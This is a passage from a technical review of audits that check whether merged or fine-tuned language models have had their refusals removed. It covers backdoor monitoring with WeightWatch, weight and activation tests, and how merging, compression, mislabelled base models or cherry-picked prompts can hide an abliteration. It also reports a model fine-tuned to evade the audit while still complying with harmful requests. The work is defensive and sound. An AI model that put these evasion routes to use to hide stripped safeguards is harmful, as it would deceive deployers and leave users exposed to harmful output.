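Zhong and Raghunathan's WeightWatch uses the strongest pieces of the weight differences to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, it takes the two matrices that write to the model's running activations and keeps the top 20 output directions of each matrix's weight difference. It then runs ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model and, for each direction, records the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. It flags any later conversation in which a token's similarity to a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

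This procedure limits the rate of false alarms. If a new conversation is of the same kind as the recorded ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among them along a given direction. With n conversations including the new one, it has a 1/n chance of ranking highest and a 1/n chance of ranking lowest. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is 4 percent with 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. In the backdoor tests, the measured rate was below 1 percent.

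Those tests used models that comply with harmful requests only when a trigger is present. WeightWatch flagged at least 93 percent of the triggered replies in eight of nine combinations of training method and trigger type, and 67 percent in the ninth. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the low figure to trigger words, such as "2024", that also occur in ordinary chats. Their repeat of the test with rarer trigger words only partly supports this, because the share flagged from the prompt alone rose from 27 to 53 percent, but the share flagged by the end of the reply rose only to 70 percent.

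A backdoor is easy to notice because ordinary users almost never type the trigger. Missing refusals in the hobbyist's merge may be harder to notice. If the merge has lost its refusals altogether, it answers harmful requests the same way every time, and any such requests in the recorded conversations become part of the normal range. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test WeightWatch on abliterated models.

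They also used the directions to find out what a developer had trained a chat model to do. They ran a million conversations through three chat models, collected those with the most extreme activations along each direction, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what each direction's conversations had in common. The word "refusal" appeared in 5.5 percent of the summaries for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.4 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B and 1.6 percent for OLMo 7B. Refusal training evidently leaves recognisable directions in the weights, but counting them doesn't measure how well a model refuses. For example, maths made up between 5 and 8 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning data and 1.5 percent of its directions, but the model solved only 8.5 percent of the GSM8K problems.

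Some of the directions control refusal. In a model with an extra defence against harmful output, removing activations along directions from WeightWatch and adding a short prefix to the prompt raised compliance with HarmBench requests from 9.6 to 82 percent.

### Comparing an ingredient with a known removal of refusal

WeightWatch can be used without first identifying which directions matter for refusal. The overlap test in SkillSafe-Bench identifies them using an abliterated copy of the base model, which has had refusal removed. Ma and colleagues subtract the copy's weights from the base model's and keep the top output directions of the difference in each layer, which they call the safety subspace. The overlap of a task vector is the share of its energy that lies in that subspace.

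In the example with two columns, the subspace is the single direction (0.6, 0.8). The abliteration has an overlap of 1. The change with the columns (2, 0) and (0, 3) has scores of 1.2 and 2.4 along that direction, so its overlap is (1.2² + 2.4²)/13, or 0.55. In a real model, an unrelated change has a much lower overlap because there are far more directions. A change spread evenly over 4,096 output directions has an overlap of 0.002 with a subspace of eight of them.

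To check that the subspace matters for refusal, Ma and colleagues removed its top direction from Qwen2.5-7B. The harmful compliance rate rose from 20 to 64 percent, while the GSM8K score fell only from 80 to 79 percent.

The test clearly separated the ingredients in the main benchmark. The uncensored ingredient had an overlap of 0.99 on all three bases, while the maths and coding ingredients had about 0.001. Ingredients for medicine, finance and law had the same overlap as maths. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.99 is partly due to the uncensored ingredient being made with the same recipe as the abliterated copy used to define the subspace. Public Qwen2.5-7B checkpoints made in other ways gave much less consistent results.

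| Checkpoint | Overlap | Harmful compliance before merging |
|---|---|---|
| Huihui abliterated v2 (same recipe) | 0.99 | 61% |
| Josiefied abliterated v2 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Nerd uncensored v1.0 | 0.29 | 67% |
| Josiefied abliterated v1 | 0.003 | 21% |
| Nerd uncensored v1.1 | 0.002 | 42% |
| Orion Uncensored (ordinary training) | 0.001 | 63% |

The overlap test fails most seriously on Orion, whose maker removed refusals by ordinary training. Orion's overlap is 0.001, the same as a maths ingredient's, so a deployer using the test would have accepted it. Yet merging it raised harmful compliance in Qwen2.5-7B from 20 to 47 percent. Any threshold low enough to catch Orion would also flag the maths, law and medicine ingredients.

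The test misses Orion because it measures whether a change points in the same direction as one known edit. There are other ways to remove refusals, such as changing how later layers respond to the refusal direction. Orion's task vector was also short, at only 0.12 times the length of the abliteration difference. High overlap is therefore good evidence that someone used a similar recipe, but auditors have almost no reason to conclude from low overlap that a model still refuses.

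A repair experiment supports this reading. Ma and colleagues removed the part of each task vector that lay in the safety subspace and merged what was left. Harmful compliance fell from 46 to 18 percent in the merge with the ingredient whose overlap was 0.99, from 62 to 42 percent with Josiefied v2 (overlap 0.32), and only from 47 to 45 percent with Orion. The removal undid nearly all the damage in the first merge and almost none in the Orion merge.

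### Combining weights and activations

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) combines a measure of the weight difference with a measure of the activations. The audit needs a candidate model, a trusted reference model and a contrast set of 500 matched prompt pairs.

The activation measure is based on the refusal directions of the reference model, computed by subtracting averages as before. For each model, Hurtado measures how far apart the average harmful and harmless prompts are along those directions, and takes the mean over the middle third of the layers. The activation-gap ratio is

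ρ = gap in the candidate / gap in the reference model

A candidate with intact refusals has a ratio near 1, and the ratio falls towards 0 as the refusal direction disappears.

The weight measure is the rank-one energy fraction, the share of a weight difference's energy that lies in its strongest piece:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …)

Hurtado averages this measure over the same two types of matrix that WeightWatch uses, again in the middle third of the layers. The measure is 1 for a pure abliteration and close to 0 for a change spread over many directions.

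The two measures have different ranges, so Hurtado standardises each one before adding them. Standardising means subtracting the mean of a reference population of models and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives a z-score:

score = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

The minus sign makes a small activation gap raise the score. Suppose both measures have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4 in the population, and the auditor flags scores above 0. (These numbers are invented.)

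| Candidate | ρ | E₁ | z(−ρ) | z(E₁) | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated | 0.2 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +2.0 | yes |
| Refusal removed along other directions | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 | yes |
| Harmless low-rank edit | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Harmless full fine-tune | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | no |

The weight measure is useful because, as the second row shows, an edit can remove refusal while leaving most of the gap along the original direction. The activation measure alone would miss such an edit. Hurtado found the same weakness in the activation measure when testing models trained to reason at length before answering. In these models, refusal may be determined during the reasoning, after the point where the audit reads the activations. In the third row, the activation gap prevents a false alarm.

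Ma and colleagues write that Hurtado's weight measure misses edits that remove several directions, but Hurtado reports that it catches the edits of this kind that the activation gap misses. The formula allows both outcomes. Removing four directions of equal energy from the same matrix gives a fraction of 0.25, while removing one direction from each layer gives a fraction of 1 in every layer, even if the direction differs between layers.

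### How accurate is the combined audit?

Hurtado tested the audit on 57 uncensored and 37 harmless public models from the Qwen, DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. He labelled models as uncensored based on how a guard model, Qwen3Guard, classified their replies to harmful prompts. A guard model from another family gave the same result for 55 of the 59 models with saved replies.

The main result is an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.95. This is the chance that a randomly chosen uncensored model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. Of the 57 × 37 = 2,109 possible pairs here, the audit put about 2,000 in the right order.

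AUROC measures only the ranking, and a deployer also needs a threshold. Hurtado chose the one with the largest difference between the share of uncensored models caught and the share of harmless models flagged. It caught 53 of the 57 uncensored models and flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. Because Hurtado had chosen this threshold on the same models, in a harder test the threshold was chosen without one model family and then applied to that family. The last three columns show the results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of uncensored models caught and the share of harmless models not flagged.

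| Method | AUROC | Uncensored models caught | Harmless models flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score | 0.95 | 90% | 11% | 0.89 |
| Weight measure alone | 0.90 | 72% | 11% | 0.81 |
| Activation gap alone | 0.84 | 83% | 27% | 0.78 |
| Messenger's scanner with a reference model | 0.66 | 42% | 20% | 0.61 |

The combined score was clearly better than either measure alone, though the 95 percent interval for its balanced accuracy runs from 0.83 to 0.95. A flag is less reliable when uncensored models are rarer than in the test set, where they made up 61 percent. If 100 of 1,000 models on a company's shortlist were uncensored, the same error rates would give 90 correct flags and 99 false ones.

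Hurtado's selection of models probably made the task easier. Of the 71 models from the uncensored collection that went through the full procedure, Hurtado left out 14 because they still refused. Some of these may have had edited weights and a high energy fraction, so a deployer auditing similar models might get false alarms that the test does not count. In a separate check, Hurtado removed a direction at right angles to the refusal direction, and the model still refused even though the energy fraction was 1.0.

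### Which harmless models set off false alarms?

Among harmless models, the audit flagged three of the 26 ordinary fine-tunes (12 percent), two of the nine merges (22 percent) and neither of the two general instruction-tuned models. The sample is too small to support Hurtado's conclusion that false alarms concentrate in merges. If ordinary fine-tunes and merges had the same risk, at least two of the five false alarms would fall among the merges about 38 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for the merge rate runs from about 3 to 60 percent.

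A bigger gap for the company is that the test included merges only among the harmless models. The 57 uncensored models had been abliterated or fine-tuned to stop refusing, and none was a merge made with an uncensored model. The test therefore gives a rough idea of how often the audit would flag a harmless merge, but not of how often it would flag a harmful one.

Edits that strengthen refusal can also raise the weight measure. The weight difference has the same singular values whether a component is added or subtracted, so the energy fraction can't distinguish an edit that doubles the refusal direction from one that deletes it. Hurtado tested an abliterated model with added refusal training. It refused every harmful prompt, compared with 12 percent without that training, but its energy fraction was still 1.0. The abliteration might account for some of that value, but the formula can't separate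 the two kinds of edit in any case. None of Hurtado's harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the false-alarm rate could be higher on a hub where such models are common.

Someone who knows how the audit works can also train a model to avoid being flagged. Hurtado fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to lower its energy fraction and keep its activation gap wide while still complying with harmful requests. After 600 training steps, the fraction was 0.29 and the gap ratio was 1.82, both typical of a harmless model, but the guard model judged the fine-tuned model's replies to all 20 test prompts unsafe. Fine-tuning for an ordinary purpose, such as better arithmetic, is unlikely to have this effect by accident. In six ordinary fine-tunes that removed refusals, the energy fraction stayed high.

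### Do thresholds carry over to other kinds of change?

A threshold that works for one method of changing a model can fail completely for another. In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) made 38 LoRA adapters for one small Llama chat model and summarised each weight difference by its size, the spread of its singular values and its main directions. Paul trained some of the adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and swapped the labels in some pairs to favour harmful answers and in others to favour unhelpful ones.

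A simple classifier separated these DPO adapters from healthy ones with an AUROC of 1.00. However, Paul made all the healthy adapters by ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, so the classifier may have learned to recognise DPO rather than harm. Comparing only DPO adapters avoids this problem. In that comparison, the classifier also perfectly separated adapters trained to give harmful answers from those trained to give unhelpful ones, but the test included only five adapters.

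Paul then tested the classifier on adapters made without training, by writing a refusal-weakening direction directly into the LoRA matrices. The classifier scored every one of them as healthier than every DPO adapter, giving an AUROC of 0.00. These adapters reduced the model's output to repetitive nonsense, so they are not a realistic example of an uncensored model, but they show that a classifier that detects one kind of change perfectly can rank another kind in exactly the wrong order.

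Among the adapters trained with DPO, the weights did carry some information about behaviour. Those trained towards harmful answers complied with 26.6 percent of harmful requests on average, compared with 11.2 percent for the healthy ones. Those trained towards unhelpful answers complied with 15.3 percent, although the classifier identified them as changed just as reliably as the harmful ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the harmful compliance rate.

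### How a merge can hide a removal of refusal

Merging could make a threshold set on single fine-tunes fail. Suppose one model in the merge is abliterated, and its change to a given matrix lies in a single direction with an energy of 1, so its energy fraction is also 1. The other model is a harmless fine-tune whose change has a total energy of 9, spread evenly over 900 directions, so each direction has an energy of 0.01.

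Someone adds both to the base with the same merge coefficient, λ. Multiplying a change by λ multiplies its energy by λ², so the abliteration contributes λ² and the fine-tune contributes 9λ². The energy fraction of the merge is

λ² / (λ² + 9λ²) = 1/10

Although the fraction has fallen from 1 to 0.1, a coefficient of 1 means the merge still contains the entire abliteration. If the fine-tune has no effect on refusal, the merge therefore refuses as rarely as the abliterated model.

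The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Both ingredients started from the same base, and the auditor subtracts that base.
- The merging method adds the task vectors as they are, without trimming entries or dropping them at random.
- The two changes are unrelated, meaning that their input directions are at right angles and so are their output directions. The energies then add up, and the abliteration remains a separate piece.
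- No single direction in the harmless change has more energy than the abliteration.
- The proportions are similar in all the matrices that the auditor averages over.

In real models these conditions hold only roughly, and the result depends on how large the harmless change is.

| Energy of the harmless change | Energy fraction of the merge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.10 |

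Using the weight measure alone with a cut-off of 0.5, Hurtado caught 90 percent of the uncensored models and flagged 22 percent of the harmless ones. With that cut-off, an auditor would miss the abliteration whenever the harmless change had more energy. Some harmless changes are too small to cause a miss. In SkillSafe-Bench, the task vector for medicine was 0.78 times as long as the abliteration difference, so it had about 0.61 times the energy and would leave the fraction at about 0.62, above the cut-off. But task vectors can differ much more in length. The refusal vector that Choudhary and colleagues merged was four to five times as long as the grading vector, so it had 16 to 25 times the energy.

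Hurtado's results include a mild case of the same effect. An abliterated Qwen3 model had an energy fraction of 1.0 when measured against its own chat model, and 0.77 when the weight difference also included all of the chat training.

The combined audit might still miss the merge even with the activation gap added. In the invented population above, the abliterated model scored +2.0. If the merge has the same gap ratio of 0.2 but an energy fraction of 0.1, its z-scores are +1.0 and −1.25. The total is −0.25, so the auditor would not flag it.

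The merge coefficient cancels out of the formula, so the energy fraction also can't measure the strength of an edit. A merge that adds only an abliterated ingredient has a fraction near 1 at any coefficient, even though its harmful compliance rate rises with the coefficient.

The overlap test loses less in this example. If the abliteration has an overlap of 0.99 and the fine-tune 0.001, the merge has an overlap of about 0.1, which is still about 100 times the value for an ordinary skill. An auditor would catch the merge with a threshold of 0.01 but miss it with a threshold of 0.5. The test only works if the auditor already has a copy of the abliteration recipe, so it wouldn't help with a merge that contains Orion.

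Merging can also raise the energy fraction. Suppose three harmless fine-tunes each have a total energy of 1. In each, 0.3 of the energy is in a piece that all three share, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same chat format, and the rest is unrelated. Adding them triples the strength of the shared piece, so its energy becomes 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, while the unrelated parts add up to only 2.1. The fraction rises from 0.3 to 0.56, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, although each fine-tune alone is below it.

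## Which audit assumptions fail when a third party does the merging?

The calculation of how a merge can hide an abliteration assumed that the auditor subtracts the right base model. Whoever made the merge knows which base that is, but the company using the hobbyist's model has only the description on the hub. Most audits depend on something in that description or on a choice the hobbyist never wrote down.

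| Assumption | Audits that depend on it |
|---|---|
| The declared base is the true base | weight differences, comparisons of activations with a reference model |
| The reference model is trustworthy | the same audits, and comparisons of harmful compliance before and after the merge |
| The ingredients and coefficients are known | the overlap test on task vectors, tests of single ingredients |
| Ingredients that pass separately also pass together | every audit done before the merge |
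| The chat template, system prompt and number format match those tested | scored replies, activation thresholds, weight differences |
| The merger did not select the model with the audit's own prompts | any audit with public prompts |

### Is the declared base the true base?

A model's page on Hugging Face has a field for the base model. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that uploaders fill it in voluntarily and that no mechanism checks what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite a count showing that more than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face had no parent model listed.

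If the auditor subtracts the wrong base, the result is

merged model − wrong base = (merged model − true base) + (true base − wrong base)

Only the first bracket describes what the third party changed. If the two bases are successive versions of one chat model, the second bracket contains all the changes from the developer's training between those versions. The auditor may then attribute the developer's changes to the third party, or miss a small edit the third party made.

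The best evidence on mismatched bases concerns LoRA adapters, which are often used as merge ingredients. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) tested 80 adapters drawn at random from Hugging Face search results, 40 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 40 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. An adapter passed if its configuration file named exactly the model searched for as its base and its weight change was large enough to have an effect. Only 6 of the 80 (7.5 percent) passed. Eighteen did not load. Of the 62 that did, 41 (66 percent) named a different base and 11 had almost no effect.

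The mismatch rate was 43 percent for Llama and 96 percent for Mistral, where nearly all the adapters were for version 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0.3. It was between 81 and 91 percent in similar samples for two smaller Llama models and a Qwen model.

Aharon and colleagues measured how often a person who searches for a model by name would pick an adapter made for another one. An adapter for Mistral v0.2 counts as a mismatch here, but it works as intended for someone who has v0.2. These figures therefore do not mean that two thirds of uploaders misstate their base. The check also relies on the configuration file being correct, so it can't detect a false entry.

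A third party can damage a merge just by carelessly choosing an adapter trained on the wrong base model. One adapter's hub page presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file listed Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four sound adapters, the merged model's score on the GSM8K arithmetic problems fell from 61.5 to 38.1 percent. They did not measure the effect on refusals. The finding that a maths ingredient left the refusals of Qwen and Llama intact came from ingredients trained on the right base, so a deployer can't assume that it holds for a mismatched one.

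A quick check of the model's output would not have revealed the problem. Aharon and colleagues compared next-token probabilities with and without each adapter on ten short prompts. The mismatched adapter changed the probabilities by 0.10 on their divergence measure, which is within the range of 0.01 to 0.42 for the four sound adapters.

### What a lineage fingerprint can show

An auditor can also try to identify the base model from the weights. Fine-tuning changes weights only a little, so a model stays measurably closer to its ancestor than to independently trained models. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) score how closely two models are related using only their weights. Their score correctly identified three related and seven unrelated models among public Llama-2 checkpoints.

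Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, samples weights at the same positions in every model and compares them with those of 37 well-known base models. It needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model. In a test on models with documented parents, it picked the right parent in all 13 cases, and none of 107 wrong pairings reached its threshold.

Those results are good, but the test was small, and the tool is weakest on the most common error in the adapter audit. Bin Adil and Aamir report that a fine-tune can match both Mistral-7B v0.1 and v0.3 because the two bases are so closely related, in which case the tool reports a tie. They also warn that other researchers have defeated fingerprints once thought robust.

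A correct fingerprint match shows only where a model came from. This is true even when the fingerprint is the refusal direction itself, as in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026). Xu and Sheng averaged the direction over each model's middle layers and compared models by cosine similarity. The closest match was the right family for all 76 derived models they tested.

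| Compared with the base model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Compressed copies | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Merges | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Two models with their alignment deliberately broken | about 0.5 |
| Independently trained models | below 0.1 |

The two models with broken alignment still matched their own family far better than any other. A deployer who used this fingerprint to check the declared base would correctly confirm it, even though the model no longer refuses. A similarity as low as 0.5 might be a warning, but two examples are too few to set a threshold. The abliterated Gemma in Messenger's test also stayed far above 0.5 while complying with every request.

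### Is the reference model trustworthy?

A company that has confirmed a merge's lineage may still mistakenly compare it with the wrong version of the base model, though this may do little harm. When Hurtado compared the abliterated Qwen3 model with the version trained only on next-word prediction, instead of with the chat model it was made from, the weight signal fell from 1.0 to 0.77, but the audit still flagged the model. This is only one case, and a merge with larger harmless ingredients would leave a smaller margin for the same mistake.

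A compromised reference is far more serious. Both of Hurtado's signals measure how far the candidate has moved from the reference, so if the reference has already lost its refusals, a candidate without refusals may hardly differ from it. The combined audit failed in both cases Hurtado tried. A better threshold would not help, because the comparison contains no evidence of the removal.

This can happen without any dishonesty. The hobbyist might have started from Orion Uncensored, whose maker had trained away its refusals, and declared it as the base on the hub. An accurate audit against that base would report little change. The company would need to compare the merge with the original chat model instead.

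Hurtado's remedy is to get the reference from its publisher, along with a signed checksum. A checksum is a short string computed from a file. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the file changes the checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same checksum. The publisher signs the checksum with a private key, so anyone can verify that a downloaded copy is the file the publisher released.

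The checksum has to cover every weight file. Those that Aharon and colleagues published for their base models cover the configuration file and the first three weight files, so they would not reveal a change in a later one. A complete signed checksum still leaves three gaps:

- The hobbyist may have started from a different copy. The merge is a new file, so the publisher's signature says nothing about it, and the company needs a lineage fingerprint to connect the two.
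- The publisher's own model may refuse poorly, as the standard Mistral chat model does.
- A harmless conversion, such as saving the weights in another format, changes the checksum as thoroughly as an attack does.

Hurtado also mentions hardware attestation, in which a secure processor signs a record of how a model was made. Here the record would have to cover the merge, and the hobbyist would have had to create it while merging. A simpler precaution is to send the reference model the same harmful requests as the merged model. Hurtado suggests auditing the reference model too, but has not tested this.

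### Does the deployer know the ingredients and coefficients?

The overlap test requires the ingredient itself, and the harm from an uncensored ingredient grows with its coefficient. But a model's hub description may list neither the ingredients nor the coefficients. Han and Takahashi treat missing recipes as normal for organisations that load public fine-tunes.

Bin Adil and Aamir show that an auditor can sometimes recover the recipe. Most merging methods add up weights in fixed proportions, so the merge's sampled weights are nearly the same mixture of the ingredients' samples. The ingredients resemble one another too closely for a direct fit, because they all contain the same base. Subtracting the base first removes what they share and leaves only the task vectors:

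merged model − base ≈ β₁ × (first task vector) + β₂ × (second task vector) + …

In the two-weight example from the beginning, the base was (1.0, 1.0), the task vectors were (0.4, −0.2) for maths and (−0.1, −0.8) for role-play, and averaging gave a merge with weights (1.15, 0.5). Subtracting the base leaves (0.15, −0.5). The only way to make this from the two task vectors is to take half of each, so the auditor can recover both coefficients without asking the hobbyist.

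Bin Adil and Aamir tested public merges with a published recipe and recovered the proportions of a DARE and TIES merge to within 0.011. These methods drop or trim individual entries, so the equation does not hold for single weights, but the errors largely average out over hundreds of thousands of weights.

The method works only if the auditor's list of candidates includes the right ingredients, and it can't include one that the hobbyist trained privately. If the auditor in the example doesn't know about the role-play model and fits only the maths model, the best coefficient is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and (−0.17, −0.34) remains unexplained. That remainder shows that something is missing, which may be another ingredient or further training after the merge. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore measure how much better a mixture fits than the best single candidate, on a scale where an exact merge scores near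 1. A merge with later fine-tuning scores about 0.4. A model that isn't a merge can reach 0.25, because adding any candidate improves the fit a little, so the tool reports a merge only at 0.30 or above.

A known ingredient can also have a negative coefficient, which moves the merge away from whatever that ingredient learned. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the coefficients that best preserved arithmetic, they found −0.5 for the maths adapter. If a third party gave a negative coefficient to an ingredient that had made the model refuse more reliably, the ingredient would pass every safety test and still weaken refusal in the merge.

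### Do ingredients that pass separately pass together?

A merge can answer a harmful request that each of its component models refuses, so even a company with the full merge recipe can't rely on testing the components separately. Suppose a request's refusal margin is the model's score for opening with a refusal minus its score for opening with an answer, and the model refuses when the margin is positive. For one harmful request, the base model has a margin of 3.0, and two fine-tunes each lower it by 1.8 for unrelated, harmless reasons. Each fine-tune alone has a margin of 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2 and still refuses. If the effects are additive, a merge with both coefficients at 1 has a margin of 3.0 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −0.6 and answers.

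A real test uses many requests, and some have margins closer to zero in the base model than others. Suppose these margins are spread evenly between 1 and 6, and each fine-tune lowers all of them by 1.8.

| Model | Margin of the request that starts at 3.0 | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 0% |
| First fine-tune | 1.2 | 16% |
| Second fine-tune | 1.2 | 16% |
| Merge, both coefficients 1 | −0.6 | 52% |
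| Merge, both coefficients 0.5 | 1.2 | 16% |

Each fine-tune fulfils the requests that started below 1.8, and the merge with coefficients of 1 fulfils those that started below 3.6. The merge fulfils 52 percent of requests, much more than the sum of the two separate rates, because most of them are requests that neither fine-tune would fulfil alone.

The last row shows that the merging method matters. With averaging, the merge's margin is the average of the ingredients' margins, so it can't be negative if theirs are all positive. For this request, the merge refuses as long as the two coefficients add up to less than 3.0/1.8, or about 1.67. Real networks are less regular than this. The Qwen merges that scored below both parents on ToxiGen came from averaging-type methods, so averaging offers some reassurance but no guarantee.

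In Aharon and colleagues' arithmetic results, the effect of merging several adapters was close to the sum of their separate effects. Their unmerged Llama model solved 70.7 percent of the GSM8K problems. Applied one at a time, the four sound adapters changed that score by −2.2, −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 percentage points, a total of −10.6. Adding all four at a coefficient of 1 lowered it by 10.4 points in one run and 9.2 in another. At a coefficient of 0.5, the loss almost disappeared. Refusals may not follow the same pattern, but losses that each look tolerable can clearly accumulate.

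*Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that someone can also bring about such a failure on purpose, with adapters that are each harmless alone.

A deployer therefore needs to test the merged model even after testing each ingredient. The separate tests still help trace a failure to its source. They can also be too strict, since an ingredient that lowers the margin from 3.0 to −1.0 when tested alone would lower it only to 1.0 when merged with a coefficient of 0.5.

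### Do the template, system prompt and number format match?

Each source model may have learned a different chat template (the fixed text around the user's message), but the merged model normally comes with only one, which the person merging the models chose or the merging software copied. If the company's own software applies a different template, its staff will use the model in a form that nobody tested.

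Omitting the chat template can greatly affect one model's score and leave another's unchanged. Aharon and colleagues ran a programming test without chat templates. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got its usual score of 62.8 percent, but Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 got 4.3 percent, against a published score of about 30. The system prompt can affect refusals just as much, as Arditi and colleagues' abliterated Llama-2 showed. Ma and colleagues used the same template, system prompt and way of choosing each token for all their merges, which makes the comparison between merges fair, but the rates apply only to those settings.

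People also compress models after merging them, often to about 4 bits per weight, to run them on cheaper machines. Compression seems to affect activations little, since Xu and Sheng's refusal fingerprint and Messenger's separation for Llama both barely changed. This evidence doesn't cover audits of weight differences, and Hurtado's set of harmless models contained no compressed ones.

A rough calculation suggests that compression could hide an abliteration from the weight signal. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between a 4-bit Mistral model and its 16-bit original. If the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights, they have 1/0.998² − 1, or about 0.4 percent, of the weights' energy. Abliteration removes one of 4,096 output directions, which holds about 0.024 percent of the energy if the weights are spread evenly over those directions. The rounding errors would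 then have about 16 times the energy of the abliteration. The energy fraction, which is the share of the weight difference held by its strongest piece, would fall from 1 to about 1/17, or 0.06, a value typical of a harmless fine-tune.

The company should therefore compare weights in the uncompressed files and test replies from the compressed version that its staff will use. If the hobbyist published only the compressed version, the weight audit loses most of its value. A judge's error rates may also change after a merge, even when the settings match.

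### Did the merger select the model with the audit's own prompts?

Most audits use public prompts. SkillSafe-Bench uses HarmBench, and Hurtado's contrast set takes its 500 harmful prompts from three public collections, including HarmBench. A conscientious hobbyist may well use the same prompts to choose between versions of a merge. The chosen version will then look better on those prompts than on new ones.

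Suppose the hobbyist makes 20 merges with slightly different coefficients, and each would comply with 8 percent of all requests of this kind. The hobbyist tests every merge on 100 public requests and publishes the one with the fewest harmful replies. A single merge has about a 3.7 percent chance of giving three or fewer. If the results for the 20 merges were independent, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

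1 − (1 − 0.037)²⁰ ≈ 0.53

The published merge would therefore show a rate of 3 percent or less more often than not, although its true rate is still 8 percent. The real effect is smaller because similar merges tend to fail on the same requests. But if the company repeats the test with the same 100 requests, it will get the same misleadingly low rate, because the hobbyist used those requests to choose the merge.

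Aharon and colleagues guard against this by choosing coefficients on one set of arithmetic problems and reporting results on another. The chosen coefficients raised accuracy by 8.5 points on the 200 problems used for the search and by 6.9 points on the full test. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it is in the expected direction.

Public requests can lose their value through selection, and the company has no way to find out how many versions the hobbyist tried. They can also lose value because an ingredient model's maker may have trained it to refuse those exact requests. The merge could then refuse the familiar wording but answer a paraphrase. The company can avoid both problems by writing or commissioning new harmful requests and keeping them private.

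### Which audits does each level of access permit?

The audits open to a deployer depend on what the merger has disclosed.

| Access | Audits it permits | Main assumption left |
|---|---|---|
| Replies only | scored replies to harmful and harmless requests; a test of lineage from outputs | the model behind the interface stays the same |
| Weights | also activation separation, refusal probability at the first token, lineage fingerprints | thresholds from other models fit this one |
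| Weights and true base | also weight differences, activation gap ratio, Hurtado's combined audit, WeightWatch, before-and-after comparisons of replies | the base itself refuses reliably |
| Full recipe | also the overlap test on each ingredient, tests of single ingredients, rebuilding the merge | the listed ingredient files are the ones used |

The lineage test in the first row comes from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). A fine-tuned model's outputs usually stay close to its parent's, so the test checks statistically whether two models' outputs are closer than chance would explain. The evaluation covered more than 600 models from Hugging Face, none larger than 4 billion parameters.

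Access to the true base model makes the largest measured difference. In Hurtado's test on held-out model families, Messenger's scanner without a reference caught 35 percent of the uncensored models and flagged 6 percent of the harmless ones. The combined audit caught 90 percent of the uncensored models and flagged 11 percent of the harmless ones. None of the uncensored models in the test was a merge.

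With a full recipe, the company can run a stronger check than any of these statistical ones. Merging takes little computing power, so the company can download the listed ingredients, repeat the merge and compare the result with the hobbyist's file. If the merge used DARE, the company also needs the random seed that decided which entries to drop. If the two files match, apart from rounding, the recipe is true, which removes the doubts about the base, the ingredients and the coefficients. The company still has to test whether the rebuilt model refuses.

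### Does European law reach the merger?

If the third party that merged the models had legal duties to document and test the result, the company could ask for the records. The European Union's AI Act places such duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

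Merging takes far less computation than that. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 3.7 × 10²³ training operations, so the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10²³. Merging three ingredients into it takes a subtraction, a multiplication and an addition for each weight of each ingredient, or about 15 billion operations in total, which is about one eight-trillionth of the threshold. If whoever does the merging can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, and a merge falls far below that too.

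The guidelines do mention merging, in an annex on counting computation. Under that annex, the training behind the combined weights counts towards a model's cumulative total. But that total is for assessing whether a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. Even if a regulator applied the same rule to the one-third criterion, it would rarely matter, because fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens takes about 10¹⁸ operations, roughly 120,000 times fewer than the criterion requires.

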